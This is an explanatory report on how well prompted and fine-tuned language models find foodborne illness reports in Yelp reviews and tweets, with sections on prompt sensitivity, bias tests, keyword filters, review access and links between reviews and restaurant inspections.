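The most detailed published test of prompted language models on illness reports comes from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). Laurence and colleagues began with about a million restaurant reviews that Yelp had released for research. They searched these for about 60 words and phrases, from "norovirus" to "the squits", and kept the roughly 1% that matched, about 11,500 reviews. They left "ill" off the list because it matched too many misspellings of "I'll".

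Annotators then labelled 3,069 of these reviews using rules written with the agency's epidemiologists. A review counted as an illness report if the writer blamed the restaurant's food for vomiting, diarrhoea or another gut symptom, or simply for getting "sick". The annotators excluded illnesses with another likely explanation, such as an allergy, too much alcohol or very spicy food. For example, they rejected a review about a man who vomited and broke out in hives after eating soup that contained shrimp.

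Laurence and colleagues considered excluding illnesses with implausible timing, but decided against it because so few reviews gave enough detail. One review counted even though the writer fell violently ill within 20 minutes of finishing a slice of pizza, which is too soon for the common infections. A correct flag in this study therefore means that someone blamed a restaurant for an illness, whether or not the restaurant could have caused it.

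By these rules, 37.4% of the reviews were illness reports. The rest were hard to tell from illness reports because each contained at least one word from the filter. A program that flagged every review would have had 100% recall and an F1 score of 54%.

The team tested seven language models with 8 billion to 123 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Anyone can download these models, so the agency could run them on its own computers without sending data to an outside company. Each prompt contained instructions and zero, one or five examples. The researchers tried different prompts on a fifth of the reviews, chose the best one for each model, and tested it on the other 2,456 reviews.

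For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT with 335 million parameters. Training it took most of the labelled reviews, which left 615 for testing. The best prompted model was Mistral-Large, the largest of the seven, with five examples in its prompt.

| | Mistral-Large, prompted | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in its main test | 2,456 | 615 |
| Precision | 88.5% | 83.7% |
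| Recall of illness reports | 94.9% | 87.8% |
| F1 score for illness reports | 91.6% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy in its main test | 93.4% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on the smaller test set | 92.7% | 90.2% |

In its main test, Mistral-Large identified about 878 of 925 illness reports and wrongly flagged about 113 other reviews. Its recall was seven points higher than RoBERTa's, but the two models were tested on different sets of reviews. The last row gives the fairest comparison, because both models were tested on the smaller set. Mistral-Large classified about 570 of those 615 reviews correctly, and RoBERTa about 555. The paper does not give precision and recall for Mistral-Large on that set.

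A difference of 15 reviews may be due to chance. The evidence for a real difference would be strong if RoBERTa made all of Mistral-Large's mistakes and 15 more, but weak if the two models made entirely different mistakes. Laurence and colleagues do not report how much the mistakes overlapped.

Only one of the seven prompted models clearly beat RoBERTa. On the smaller test set, two of the other six were ahead of it by less than a percentage point, one tied with it, and three were behind.

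RoBERTa was also trained on only about 2,150 reviews, a tenth of the number Columbia's team used to fine-tune BERT. Laurence and colleagues acknowledge that more labels might have narrowed the gap. With prompting, a department that has few labels can get a good result quickly, but it still needs some. The UK team used about 600 labelled reviews to choose its prompts.

### Symptoms and foods

Prompted models had a much clearer advantage in extracting details. The researchers recorded the symptoms and foods in 500 of the illness reports. They asked the language models to list the same details, and a program then sorted the answers into standard categories. The scores below are micro-F1 scores from each method's main test.

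| Task | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 91.5% (Llama-3.3-70b) | 79.6% |
| Foods | 90.6% (Command-R-32b) | 73.6% |

RoBERTa did badly because it had few examples of each category to learn from. Only 55 of the 500 reviews mentioned abdominal pain, and RoBERTa's F1 score for it was 46%, based on just six test cases. For foods, RoBERTa learned to predict very little until the team removed the rarest categories and added artificial reviews written by GPT-4o. A prompted model doesn't have this problem, because words like "cramps" and "oysters" appeared many times in its original training.

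The extracted details are less informative than the scores suggest. In 277 of the 500 reviews (55%), the writer named no specific symptom, so the correct answer was "general sickness". The sorting program was also crude, counting an "upset stomach" as diarrhoea, for instance. Errors like this don't lower the score because the researchers ran both the human and the model answers through the same program.

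The task was to list every food a review mentioned, including those the writer did not blame. The researchers did not try to work out the ingredients of a dish, so in the 2026 *Cyclospora* outbreak, a review that blamed a taco would not have been recorded under lettuce. Even when reviewers named lettuce, the best model found it in only three of six cases. Laurence and colleagues call this the weakest part of their method and suggest that future work could estimate the likely ingredients of each dish.

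The study did not ask the models how many people fell ill or how long after the meal they became ill, which were two of the three criteria in New York's pilot. Columbia's classifier had struggled to recognise when several people were ill, so it would be valuable to test prompted models on that question. A study of eye infections, *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, used language models to assess the size and severity of outbreaks from social media posts. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of restaurant reviews.

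### How much the prompt matters

The same model could do well or badly depending on the prompt. The table below gives each model's accuracy at finding illness reports with its best prompt, and the gap between its best and worst prompts during prompt selection.

| Model | Accuracy in the main test | Gap between best and worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 93.4% | 10.6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 91.2% | 12.9 points |
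| Command-R-32b | 91.1% | 7.3 points |
| Llama-3-70b | 90.4% | 22.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 89.1% | 18.8 points |
| Gemma-2-27b | 87.6% | 14.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 81.6% | 15.3 points |

Every gap was larger than the 2.5-point difference between Mistral-Large and RoBERTa on the smaller test set. A department that wrote one reasonable prompt without testing it could easily do worse than with a trained classifier. Some gaps were larger for the other tasks, reaching 44 points for symptoms with Command-R-32b and 49 points for foods with Llama-3-70b.

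The problem may be a little smaller than the table suggests. The prompts differed in their number of examples as well as their wording, and some of the worst results may have come from answers in the wrong format, which a user would notice and fix. But Laurence and colleagues warn that results from two seemingly similar prompts could differ by ten points, even with Llama-3.3-70b, the model they found most consistent across prompts.

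Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help. Including five examples instead of none raised Mistral-Large's accuracy from 90.2% to 92.3% on the reviews used to choose prompts but made almost no difference to Llama-3.3-70b's. For foods, examples made every model worse. The researchers used the same examples for all the models and did not search for better ones.

Luck in choosing the best of many prompts doesn't seem to have inflated the scores, because most of the models, including Mistral-Large, did at least as well on the test reviews as on the ones used to choose the prompts.

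### Tests for bias

The researchers also checked whether irrelevant features of a review affected accuracy. They ran these tests on Llama-3.3-70b.

To check whether spelling affected accuracy, they had the model sort the reviews by whether the language was conventional or contained slang and unusual spellings. Accuracy was 91.2% for the 1,127 conventional reviews and 91.3% for the other 1,329. The similar results are reassuring about ordinary typing errors but less so about heavy slang or dialect, because the second group includes more than half of all reviews and so must consist mostly of mild cases.

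For gender, they took reviews that mentioned only men or only women and swapped the gendered words, such as "he" for "she". In the 429 reviews about men, the swap raised accuracy from 91.4% to 91.6%, a net difference of one review. In the 395 reviews about women, it changed nothing. They then swapped words such as "wife" and "girlfriend", and accuracy stayed between 94.2% and 94.7%.

These results make a large bias of either kind unlikely. However, the method compares only total accuracy before and after each swap, which would not change if a swap turned ten correct decisions into errors and ten errors into correct decisions. Counting the individual decisions that changed would be a better test. The researchers also did not check whether accuracy varied with the type of restaurant. That could matter more to a health department, since inspectors would visit restaurants of one cuisine more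 often if the model flagged too many of their reviews.

Laurence and colleagues expected the reviews to introduce more bias than the models, and they are probably right. Higher-income British households spend more on eating out, so restaurant reviews are likely to over-represent their illnesses, and changing the model cannot correct for people who never write reviews.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

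BERT in Liu and colleagues' English test and Mistral-Large in the UK test both had an F1 score of 91.6% for illness reports, but this coincidence doesn't show that the two are equally good. Nor does Mistral-Large's headline figure of 93.4% show that it is better, because that figure is its accuracy, and BERT's accuracy in the Columbia test was 94.4%.

| Test | Texts | Share that were positive | What counted as positive |
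|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, 2019 and 2020 | 2,975 Yelp reviews, most of them chosen by an older classifier | 32% | An epidemiologist judged that the review described foodborne illness |
| Amazon | 1.3 million food reviews | 0.4% | The review was linked to a recalled product |
| UKHSA, 2025 | 2,456 Yelp reviews containing a keyword | 38% | The writer blamed the restaurant's food for an illness, with some exceptions |

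Each difference in the table can raise or lower a score without any change in the model. Rarer targets lower precision. Negatives that all contain words like "sick" are harder to reject than ordinary reviews. A labelling rule with many exceptions is harder to follow than a simple one, particularly for a model given five examples instead of thousands.

The same UK agency had run an initial version of the Yelp task, along with 15 others, in an earlier benchmark, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks* (Harris, Laurence and colleagues, 2024). Llama-3.3-70b scored 94% on that version with no examples in its prompt. The same model scored 91.2% in the 2025 study, after the researchers had revised the task and chosen the best of several prompts.

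In the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 92%, while the larger GPT-4o scored 87% and GPT-4 Turbo 84%. The larger models are unlikely to be worse at interpreting restaurant reviews, so they may have applied a slightly different definition of illness. Harris and colleagues treat the scores as a lower bound because they gave every model a simple prompt and did not try to get the best result from each.

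Testing whether prompted models are better than the system New York uses would require running both on the same reviews with the same labels. The UK team did not test Columbia's network, and its claim to have beaten the previous state of the art relies on the RoBERTa model it trained itself. The Columbia team's planned comparison with newer language models would come closer to an answer.

### Finding rare posts about other health topics

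Studies of other health topics give some idea of how newer models handle rare posts. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tweets about opioids. Such tweets, like restaurant reviews, can contain ambiguous words, since "smack" can mean heroin or a slap and "sick" can mean ill or fed up.

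Of 5,895 tweets containing "smack", only 28 were about opioids. GPT-5 flagged 30 tweets, including 25 of the 28, for a precision of 83%. Gemini flagged 72, including 27 of the 28, for a precision of 38%. Gemini wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the irrelevant tweets, but there were so many of them that its false positives outnumbered its correct flags.

The researchers also tested the models on tweets they had not filtered by keyword, and compared the models with six published lists of opioid terms.

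| | Four language models | Six word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of opioid tweets | 69% to 97% | 5% to 39% |
| Best precision | 79% | 100% |

The models caught far more of the relevant tweets than any list did, because people use misspellings and brand names that the lists leave out. However, four of the six lists had higher precision than every model. Carpenter and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile when a person will check the flagged tweets, as health departments do with flagged restaurant reviews.

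The recall figures are probably too high, for the same reason that recall was hard to measure in New York. The researchers labelled every tweet that GPT-4 flagged or classed as uncertain, but only 1,500 of those it rejected, along with 2,000 that caused errors. They left more than 260,000 tweets unlabelled and did not adjust the scores for this.

In another test, the team replaced the slang in 160 tweets with Pokémon names, to imitate new terms that the models could not have seen. On average the models still caught 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of their flags were correct. This suggests that language models can often infer a meaning from context, which no word list can do. The result is encouraging for detecting reviews that describe symptoms without using any standard word for illness, although Carpenter and colleagues did not test those. They also did not compare the language models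 with a trained classifier, so the study is evidence only that prompted models catch more than word lists.

A larger model doesn't always help when there are plenty of labels. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Infectious Disease Surveillance*, labelled 115,214 tweets to find people who said they had COVID-19. They fine-tuned several language models, including Llama-2, and compared them with older methods. The best language model had an F1 score of 93.0%, slightly below the 93.3% of the support vector machine, a method from the 1990s.

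The support vector machine's recall for actual reports of infection may have been lower than the published 93.62%. That figure is identical to its accuracy, which happens when researchers average recall over both categories in proportion to their size, and 88% of these tweets were not reports of infection. Xie and colleagues chose one of the language models for their tracking system.

The system's daily counts ran about a week ahead of official case numbers, but they were also affected by news coverage. One peak came on 2 October 2020, when President Trump announced that he had tested positive and many other people posted about their own infections. The cereal complaints of 2022 similarly surged after publicity.

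### After the UK study

UKHSA publicised its study on 14 March 2025 in *AI could help detect and investigate foodborne illness outbreaks*. Steven Riley, the agency's chief data officer, said in the announcement that further work was needed before the agency could adopt these methods routinely. UKHSA named access to real-time data as a particular obstacle. The researchers had worked with a fixed collection of old reviews, not a daily feed like New York's. UKHSA also listed misspellings and slang as possible difficulties, although the study had found no effect from them.

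UKHSA's *How we are pioneering artificial intelligence applications in public health* (2025), a blog post from the same day, presented the review work as one of three projects. The others used language models to analyse survey answers from people with HIV and to find contradictions in health guidance. Two months later, *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) tested language models on the British government's public health information. There is no public sign that the agency has since obtained a live feed of reviews or used the method in an outbreak investigation.

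There also seems to be no published test of any 2026 model on reports of foodborne illness. All seven models in the UK study date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. They would probably avoid some of Mistral-Large's 47 missed reports and 113 false flags. Other errors may be unavoidable because the review is ambiguous or the human label is wrong. In the opioid study, all four models disagreed with the human label on a tweet that mentioned "actavis". The researchers looked again and found that Actavis had made a codeine cough syrup, so the models were probably right.

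## Where a language-model pipeline gains or loses reports

In the UK test, Mistral-Large caught 94.9% of the illness reports (its recall) among reviews that researchers had already collected and filtered. In practice, reports can also be lost before and after the model reads them. A sick diner has to post something, the health department has to obtain the post, and any keyword filter has to let it through. After the model flags the report, staff have to rank it high enough to pursue, and its writer has to reply when contacted.

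A system's sensitivity, the share of illnesses it detects, is the product of the shares retained at each step. The table illustrates this for 10,000 people made ill by restaurant food.

| Step | Share that survives | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Diner posts a review | 1% | 100 |
| Department collects it | 87% | 87 |
| Keyword filter passes it | 90% | 78 |
| Model flags it | 94.9% | 74 |
| Staff choose it for follow-up | 28% | 20 |
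| Writer gives an interview | 21% | 4 |

The 1% is an assumption. The 87% is the share of all Yelp reviews from 2025 that neither Yelp nor the reviewer removed, and the 90% is roughly the share a four-term filter caught in Columbia's tests. The last two shares come from New York's pilot. Because the figures come from different years and settings, the total is only an illustration.

The number of interviews would fall from 4.3 to 4.0 if recall were 87.8%, as with RoBERTa, instead of 94.9%. It would rise to 8.6 if twice as many sick diners posted reviews, or if twice as many of those who posted agreed to be interviewed.

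### Who writes reviews

By far the largest loss comes at the start, because most people with food poisoning never review the restaurant, and those who do are not a random sample. An article in The Conversation describes models in which counties with many restaurants and many university graduates were the most likely to report food poisoning on Yelp. CDC data suggest that foodborne illness is more common among poorer people, so reports may be scarcest where they are most needed. However, places with more restaurants also have more meals to review, which could help explain the county result.

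New York's coverage is also uneven. Shaveet and colleagues found few Yelp reviews from the Bronx and Staten Island in 2023. Only 60 census tracts in the Bronx had enough inspections and possible illness reports for their analysis, compared with 195 in Manhattan. The researchers suggest that population density and the number of restaurants explain the shortage of reviews. The number of restaurants is probably part of the reason, but the number of residents explains little, because the Bronx has about 1.4 million and Manhattan has about 1.7 million.

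A better classifier can't correct for uneven reporting between neighbourhoods. If people post 100 illness reports a year in one neighbourhood and ten in another, raising recall by seven percentage points will add seven reports in the first and fewer than one in the second.

### Access to the posts

New York receives its reviews through a private arrangement with Yelp, so the program depends on one company's willingness to continue. In 2014, Harrison and colleagues said the project would add other review websites, but later accounts mention only Yelp.

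Yelp carries a small share of the reviews people write. It received about 22 million in 2025, according to its trust and safety report for that year. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports more than a billion for Google Maps. Both totals are worldwide and cover every kind of business, so the ratio for New York restaurants may be quite different.

Yelp also decides which reviews to display prominently. Its software recommended about 70% of the 2025 reviews and did not recommend another 17%. Staff removed 11%, and writers removed the remaining 2%. The software's recommendations depend on how active the writer is on Yelp and whether the review gives enough detail about the visit. A two-line complaint about vomiting from someone who opened an account just to post it could easily go unrecommended.

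It is unclear whether New York's feed includes those reviews. Columbia University's project page calls it a "raw feed", which suggests it does, but Harrison and colleagues say only that the data were already public on the website. If the feed left them out, and Yelp's software treated illness reports like other reviews, the department would lose 17 of every 100 reports, more than twice the difference in recall between Mistral-Large and RoBERTa.

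The share of reviews that Yelp's staff removed rose from 3% in Yelp's report for 2024 to 11% in 2025. The figure includes reviews lost when Yelp closes an account, and the company closed more than 1.3 million accounts in 2025, mainly because of a scam involving fake airline phone support. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Yelp was removing illness reports at the same rate.

Yelp may also temporarily stop people from posting about a business that has attracted sudden attention. In 2025 it placed more than 1,400 alerts on the pages of such businesses in the United States and removed more than 80,000 reviews. A pause could keep out reports prompted by publicity, as in the cereal case, but it would also block people who really fell ill and came to the page after hearing the news. Reports from before the publicity, which are the most useful for an early warning, would be less affected.

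A source of reports can close quickly, as Twitter did. In early 2023 the company ended free access to its data and began charging $42,000 a month for its enterprise service. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues, 2024) found 13% fewer studies using Twitter data in 2023 than in 2022, after increases every year since 2006. The full effect was probably larger, because researchers had collected much of the data for the 2023 studies before the change.

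*Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (Salathé and Mohanty, 2025) cites a survey in which 60% of Twitter-based projects had stalled, ended or moved to another platform. At $42,000 a month, a search as long as New York's ten-month Twitter trial would cost $420,000, or $21,000 for each of the 20 illnesses the trial confirmed.

Salathé and Mohanty suggest two smaller networks, Mastodon and Bluesky, as partial substitutes because both are open to researchers. They used GPT-4o mini to classify more than 90 million Mastodon posts and found enough discussion of health to track over time, but they did not check the results against official illness data. They recommend such networks mainly for tracking common diseases.

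Detecting an outbreak at one restaurant is much harder than tracking a flu trend, because it requires posts from the few people who ate there rather than just a steady sample of people. An outbreak of 30 people would have a 3.6% chance of producing at least two posts if one victim in a hundred posted, and about a 0.04% chance if one in a thousand did.

### Fake and AI-written reviews

Yelp bans reviewers from using outside AI tools to write their reviews. In 2025 its systems filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews that looked AI-written, about 2% of the total.

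A health department needs to know whether a reviewer was ill, even if a chatbot helped write the review. Yelp's filter could hide a useful report from a diner who fell ill and asked a chatbot to tidy up her account, and it might let through an invented illness typed by hand. Yelp doesn't say how many of the 500,000 reviews mentioned illness or described visits that never happened, so the size of either problem is unknown.

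Fake praise does little harm to this kind of surveillance, because it doesn't mention illness. Invented complaints are more worrying. A rival could post them, or a scammer could threaten to unless the restaurant pays, and food poisoning is an obvious accusation. With a language model, one person can quickly write twenty complaints with different symptoms and dishes. No classifier could reliably tell from the text alone that nobody was ill.

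Waiting for two separate reports gives little protection against fake complaints, since one person can open two accounts. An interview gives more protection because an investigator can ask for details and the names of other people at the meal. Inspectors in St. Louis feared bogus complaints that never came, but their project began before convincing fakes were so easy to produce.

### What the keyword filter discards

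The UK team did not check the roughly 988,500 reviews that its keyword filter discarded. Laurence and colleagues considered this a minor concern. That is reasonable for comparing models on the remaining reviews, but a health department that used the filter would miss any illness reports among the discarded reviews.

The word list required exact matches and had obvious gaps. It left out "ill", "poorly" and words for faeces, which also match complaints about dirty toilets. It included "upset stomach" and "stomach bug" but not "cramps", "stomach ache" or "stomach pain", although the researchers counted abdominal pain as a key symptom. The passage they quote about the slice of pizza contains none of the listed terms, so that review presumably passed because of a word elsewhere in it.

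The filter's recall depends on how many illness reports it discarded. If 37.4% of the 11,500 reviews it kept were illness reports, as in the labelled sample, it kept about 4,300. If one in 10,000 of the discarded reviews was also an illness report, the filter lost about 100 reports and kept 98%. If one in 1,000 was, it lost about 990 and kept 81%. In that second case, a model with 94.9% recall on the kept reviews would catch 77% of all the reports.

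The closest measurement comes from the opioid study, in which word lists caught between 5% and 39% of relevant tweets. Carpenter and colleagues found that two of the six lists contained neither "fentanyl" nor "opioid". A filter for food poisoning probably misses a much smaller share, because people often disguise what they write about drugs, while sick diners have no reason to disguise their complaints.

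### Reading every review

A department could drop the keyword filter and have a language model read every review. The model might then find reports that contain none of the keywords, but it would also have to reject many more ordinary reviews.

Suppose that 200 of 100,000 unfiltered reviews (0.2%) are illness reports, close to the rate of confirmed flags in New York's pilot. A model with 94.9% recall catches about 190 of them. Its precision then depends on its false-positive rate, the share of the other reviews that it wrongly flags.

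| False-positive rate | Source of the rate | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | Mistral-Large on filtered reviews | 7,385 | 2.5% |
| 0.77% | Gemini 2.5 Pro on tweets containing "smack" | 765 | 20% |
| 0.13% | New York's program in the 2012–2013 pilot | 134 | 59% |
| 0.1% | Assumed | 100 | 66% |

At a precision of 2.5%, staff would read about 40 reviews for each real report. But the 7.4% almost certainly overstates the rate for ordinary reviews. The UK test used only reviews that contained a keyword, and many of the reviews that were not illness reports were hard to classify. About 99% of reviews contain no keyword, and a model can reject most of them easily.

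The UK figures give a rough idea of the true rate. Of the million reviews, about 7,200 contained a keyword but were not illness reports. If Mistral-Large wrongly flagged 7.4% of those and none of the reviews without a keyword, it would make about 530 false flags, or 0.05% of all reviews. The rate would stay below 0.1% if the model wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 2,100 of the reviews without a keyword. That seems achievable, but the UK study did not test it.

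New York's 2012 program used much simpler software and had a false-positive rate of 0.13% on live reviews, although its recall was unknown. In the opioid study, GPT-5's false-positive rate was 0.09%, even though every tweet contained the ambiguous word "smack". That task may have been easier, because reviews about allergies resemble reviews about food poisoning more than tweets about smacking someone resemble tweets about heroin.

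Carpenter and colleagues warn that running a commercial model on every post can cost too much. Their 1% sample of Twitter contained about 100 million tweets from a single month. But New York's pilot received only about 7,500 reviews a week, so cost is a weak reason for a city to keep the filter. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, staff would see seven or eight false flags a week, compared with about ten in the pilot.

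Reading everything could also recover misspelled reports. Scientific American reported that New York's system missed some posts with "diarrhea" misspelled. The UK team's spelling test doesn't show how many such reports a language model would recover, because every review in the test had already matched a term on the list.

The only evidence on new slang comes from the opioid study's test with Pokémon names, in which the language models caught an average of 59% of the relevant tweets and the better of two word lists caught 10%. Salathé and Mohanty say that current models handle languages other than English far better than older methods did. That is probably true of illness reports too, but the UK team used only English reviews, and Columbia's tests of BERT relied on machine translations.

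A department that keeps its filter could still use a language model to estimate how many reports the filter discards. The model would read a large sample of the discarded reviews, and a person would verify the ones it flagged. This would give a minimum estimate, because the model would miss some reports too.

### What better recall is worth

Suppose a department investigates a restaurant once it has two illness reports, and only two exist. A model with 94.9% recall finds both 90% of the time (0.949 × 0.949), while a model with 87.8% recall finds both 77% of the time. A seven-point difference in recall therefore leads to a 13-point difference in the chance of noticing the outbreak.

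This advantage shrinks quickly as more people post. With three reports, the chances of catching at least two are 99% and 96%, so better recall helps most with outbreaks that have barely enough reports to notice. The calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent. If two friends describe the same evening in similar words, the model is more likely to catch both reports or miss both. If it always did one or the other, the chances of catching both would be 95% and 88%.

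A strict threshold can lose as many reports as a weaker model. Shaveet and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold, which New York's system also uses, may reduce sensitivity. They used 0.05 in their analysis, far below the original pilot's 0.5, and plan to test how much the choice matters.

Prompted models can have a threshold too, if the prompt allows them to answer "unsure". Carpenter and colleagues tested GPT-4 on tweets containing "lean", which can mean a drink made with codeine. Of the 236 tweets that a researcher had classified as opioid-related, GPT-4 flagged 199, rejected seven, labelled 24 "unsure" and returned an error for six.

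Treating "unsure" as "no" would lose 24 of the relevant tweets (10%). Treating it as "yes" would recover them, but someone would have to read all 865 "unsure" tweets to find them.

Reports can be overlooked when the model gives no usable answer. GPT-4 gave none for 318 of the 5,895 tweets containing "smack", mostly because a content filter blocked them. The 318 included two of the 28 tweets about opioids. Graphic reviews about vomit or blood might trigger similar filters, so a department should send unanswered reviews to a person instead of counting them as negative.

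### When the model or prompt changes

In the UK study, the choice of prompt changed a model's accuracy by 7 to 22 points. Changing the model can also affect accuracy. A department can keep a downloaded model unchanged for years, but a company that provides a model online may replace it.

Newer versions of a model are not always better at a particular task. In the UK test, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was slightly less accurate than its predecessor, Llama 3, though Llama 3.3 beat both. On the reviews that the team used to choose prompts, the upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised the best accuracy without examples in the prompt from 84.8% to 88.1%, but lowered the best accuracy with one example from 89.2% to 88.1%. The drop was about seven reviews and could be due to chance. Still, a department can't assume that a prompt will work as well after an upgrade as it did before.

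The opioid study is another example. Carpenter and colleagues developed their prompt on GPT-4 and used it unchanged with the other models. On tweets not filtered by keyword, GPT-4 caught 87% of the known opioid tweets, while GPT-5 caught about 75%, as estimated from its F1 score and precision.

This comparison favours GPT-4 because the researchers left most of the tweets that GPT-4 rejected unlabelled, so they would have missed most of the relevant tweets that only GPT-5 found. They labelled all of the "smack" tweets, and of the 28 relevant ones, GPT-5 caught 25 and GPT-4 caught 23. The results show that changing models can alter recall, but not that GPT-5 is generally worse.

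Both studies compared models on fixed sets of posts. Neither followed a working system over time, so they don't measure how its recall might change as the model is updated or people start to write differently.

### Summaries and follow-up

After a model flags a report, staff have to decide whether to pursue it. In New York's pilot, staff followed up some reports of a single illness only because they described signs of scombroid poisoning or severe neurological symptoms. If staff read a summary instead of the review, they might never see those details.

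The UK team's system for recording symptoms shows how this could happen. It covers diarrhoea, vomiting, nausea, abdominal pain and bloody stool, with "general sickness" for everything else, but it leaves out fever, rashes, confusion and changes in vision because the researchers thought these were more likely to have other causes or were too general to suggest a stomach infection.

That makes sense for counting stomach infections, but blurred vision can be a sign of botulism and a rash can be a sign of scombroid poisoning. A summary limited to these categories would also have described the liver injuries from the lentil crumbles only as "abdominal pain" and "nausea".

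Even within the categories, the best model failed to list diarrhoea for 12 of the 91 reviews that mentioned it and abdominal pain for eight of 46. None of the 500 reviews mentioned bloody stool, so the study could not test whether the model would recognise it. The researchers asked for lists of symptoms, not written summaries, so the results don't show how often a summary would omit a rare symptom. The simplest safeguard is to show staff the original reviews, which in this study were typically only about 90 words long.

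Better recall adds few interviews when most people who report illness are not interviewed. If people post 100 illness reports, raising recall from 87.8% to 94.9% correctly flags about seven more of them. If 21% of the people who wrote those seven give interviews, as in New York's pilot, the department gains about 1.5 interviews. It could gain as many by keeping the weaker model and raising the interview rate from 21% to 22.7%.

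Even 1.5 more interviews is a high estimate, because the 21% applies only to the 129 reports that New York chose to pursue. Of all 468 recent reports, 5.8% led to an interview. At that rate, seven more flags would add about 0.4 interviews.

The effect on outbreaks is even smaller. New York's system identified about 1,700 illness reports a year between 2012 and 2017. If a better model raised recall by the same amount, it would add about 140 reports a year. In the pilot, the department found one outbreak for every 156 recent reports, but over the full five years it found one for every 852. At those rates, the department would find one more outbreak every one to six years.

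Health departments can't expect Yelp to supply reviewers' contact details. In 2025 the company avoided disclosing personal information for 99% of the US accounts subject to legal demands, including those from government agencies. Harrison and colleagues suggested that review websites could instead show people a link to their local health department's reporting form as they post. A language model could recognise an illness report as soon as someone submits it, so that the website shows the link only to people who say they were ill. The form could then ask for a phone number, what the person ate and when the symptoms began.

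## Whether review signals agree with restaurant inspections, 2013 to 2026

Chicago and Las Vegas tested online leads by sending inspectors to restaurants. Other researchers have compared reviews with existing inspection records, which are public in many cities and cover nearly every restaurant. Their results range from 83% accuracy in Seattle to almost no correlation in New York. Much of the difference comes from which restaurants the researchers compared and how they combined the reviews.

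### How extreme cases raised the accuracy in Seattle

*Where Not to Eat?* (Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2013) was the first study to predict inspection results from review text. The team matched 152,000 Yelp reviews to about 13,000 inspections of 1,756 Seattle restaurants. Seattle's inspectors add penalty points for each violation, so a high score is bad. For each inspection, the team pooled the reviews posted since the previous one and fitted a model that weights each word and pair of words. The model correctly distinguished restaurants with severe violations from those with none 82.7% of the time. A model that used only past inspections was correct 72.2% of the time, so reviews looked more useful than the department's own inspection records.

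Altenburger and Ho obtained the original code and reported in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (2019) that the 82.7% came from only 612 inspections. Half were the 306 with more than 50 penalty points, the worst 2.3% of all inspections, and the other half had no penalty points. Leaving out every restaurant in between made the task much easier.

In the original results, the model's accuracy depended on the cut-off for "unhygienic". It was right 61% of the time with the lowest cut-off and 81% of the time with a cut-off of 50 points, although the reviews were no more informative.

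The way Kang and colleagues chose clean restaurants caused another problem. They took them in the order of the dataset, which listed inspections by restaurant and cuisine, so 72% of the clean inspections came from restaurants that appeared more than once, compared with about 12% in a random sample. A model could do well on these inspections by learning words specific to one restaurant, such as its name. Altenburger and Ho corrected the two problems in turn.

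| Test | Accuracy from review text | Accuracy from past inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Original 612 inspections | 83% | 72% |
| 612 inspections, clean ones chosen at random | 69% | 71% |
| All 13,000 inspections | 62% | 67% |

The last row averages the model's accuracy on the worst restaurants and its accuracy on all the others, so that the larger group doesn't dominate. If the model was right about 62% of each group, it would catch about 190 of the 306 worst results and wrongly flag about 4,800 others. Its precision would be 4%, compared with 2.3% for picking restaurants at random.

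Altenburger and Ho then predicted the penalty score itself, using 12,613 routine inspections. Guessing the average score every time gave a typical error of 14.9 points. A model using each restaurant's cuisine, postcode and inspection history had an error of 13.6 points, and adding the review text didn't reduce it. They concluded that Yelp reviews do not appear to help departments choose which restaurants to inspect.

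That conclusion is sound for reviews as a whole but weaker for illness reports. The re-analysis reduced all the reviews from an inspection period to a single set of 100 numbers, and one sentence about vomiting could easily have had little effect on them. Nobody seems to have rerun the Seattle test with a model that first picks out the illness reports.

Results from other cities are mixed. In Boston, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) compared inspectors' choices of restaurant with those of two algorithms. The one that used Yelp data did slightly better than the one that averaged past violations, and both did much better than the inspectors. *Leveraging online review platforms to support public policy*, a study whose abstract appears in barfblog's *Models for efficacy of restaurant inspections*, found that models with review data beat several baselines.

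A model built in one city may also do worse in another. Schomberg, Haimson and colleagues (2016), in *Supplementing Public Health Inspection via Social Media*, developed a keyword model on Chinese restaurants in San Francisco. In a wider sample from that city, it caught 91% of restaurants with poor ratings and wrongly flagged 26% of the rest. In New York, it caught 74% and wrongly flagged 46%. The paper reports a precision of 25% in New York, but it also states that 12% of restaurants had poor ratings, and at those rates the precision would be about 18%.

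*Predicting Food Safety Compliance for Informed Food Outlet Inspections* (Oldroyd, Morris and Birkin, 2021) predicted which food outlets in England and Wales had failing hygiene ratings without reviews, using the type of business and the characteristics of its neighbourhood. The model caught 84% of the failing outlets and wrongly flagged about 25% of the others. The rating systems differ, so this doesn't show that reviews are useless in San Francisco. But a high catch rate means little until researchers compare it with what a department could predict from information it already has.

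### More complaints about Asian restaurants

The Seattle model associated words such as "gross" and "sticky" with dirty restaurants, but also "noodle", "pho", "Thai" and "Vietnamese". It associated "German" and "Belgian" with clean ones. A health department that used the model would be choosing restaurants to inspect partly by their cuisine.

In Food Safety News (2019), Altenburger and Ho also reported signs of bias in the complaints. They matched more than 77,000 New York inspections to food poisoning complaints made through 311, and also examined the Seattle reviews. Asian restaurants were more likely to receive complaints than other restaurants with the same inspection score. Since diners rarely know which meal made them ill, they may rely on their expectations. One Yelp reviewer wrote of expecting every restaurant in Chinatown to be dirty.

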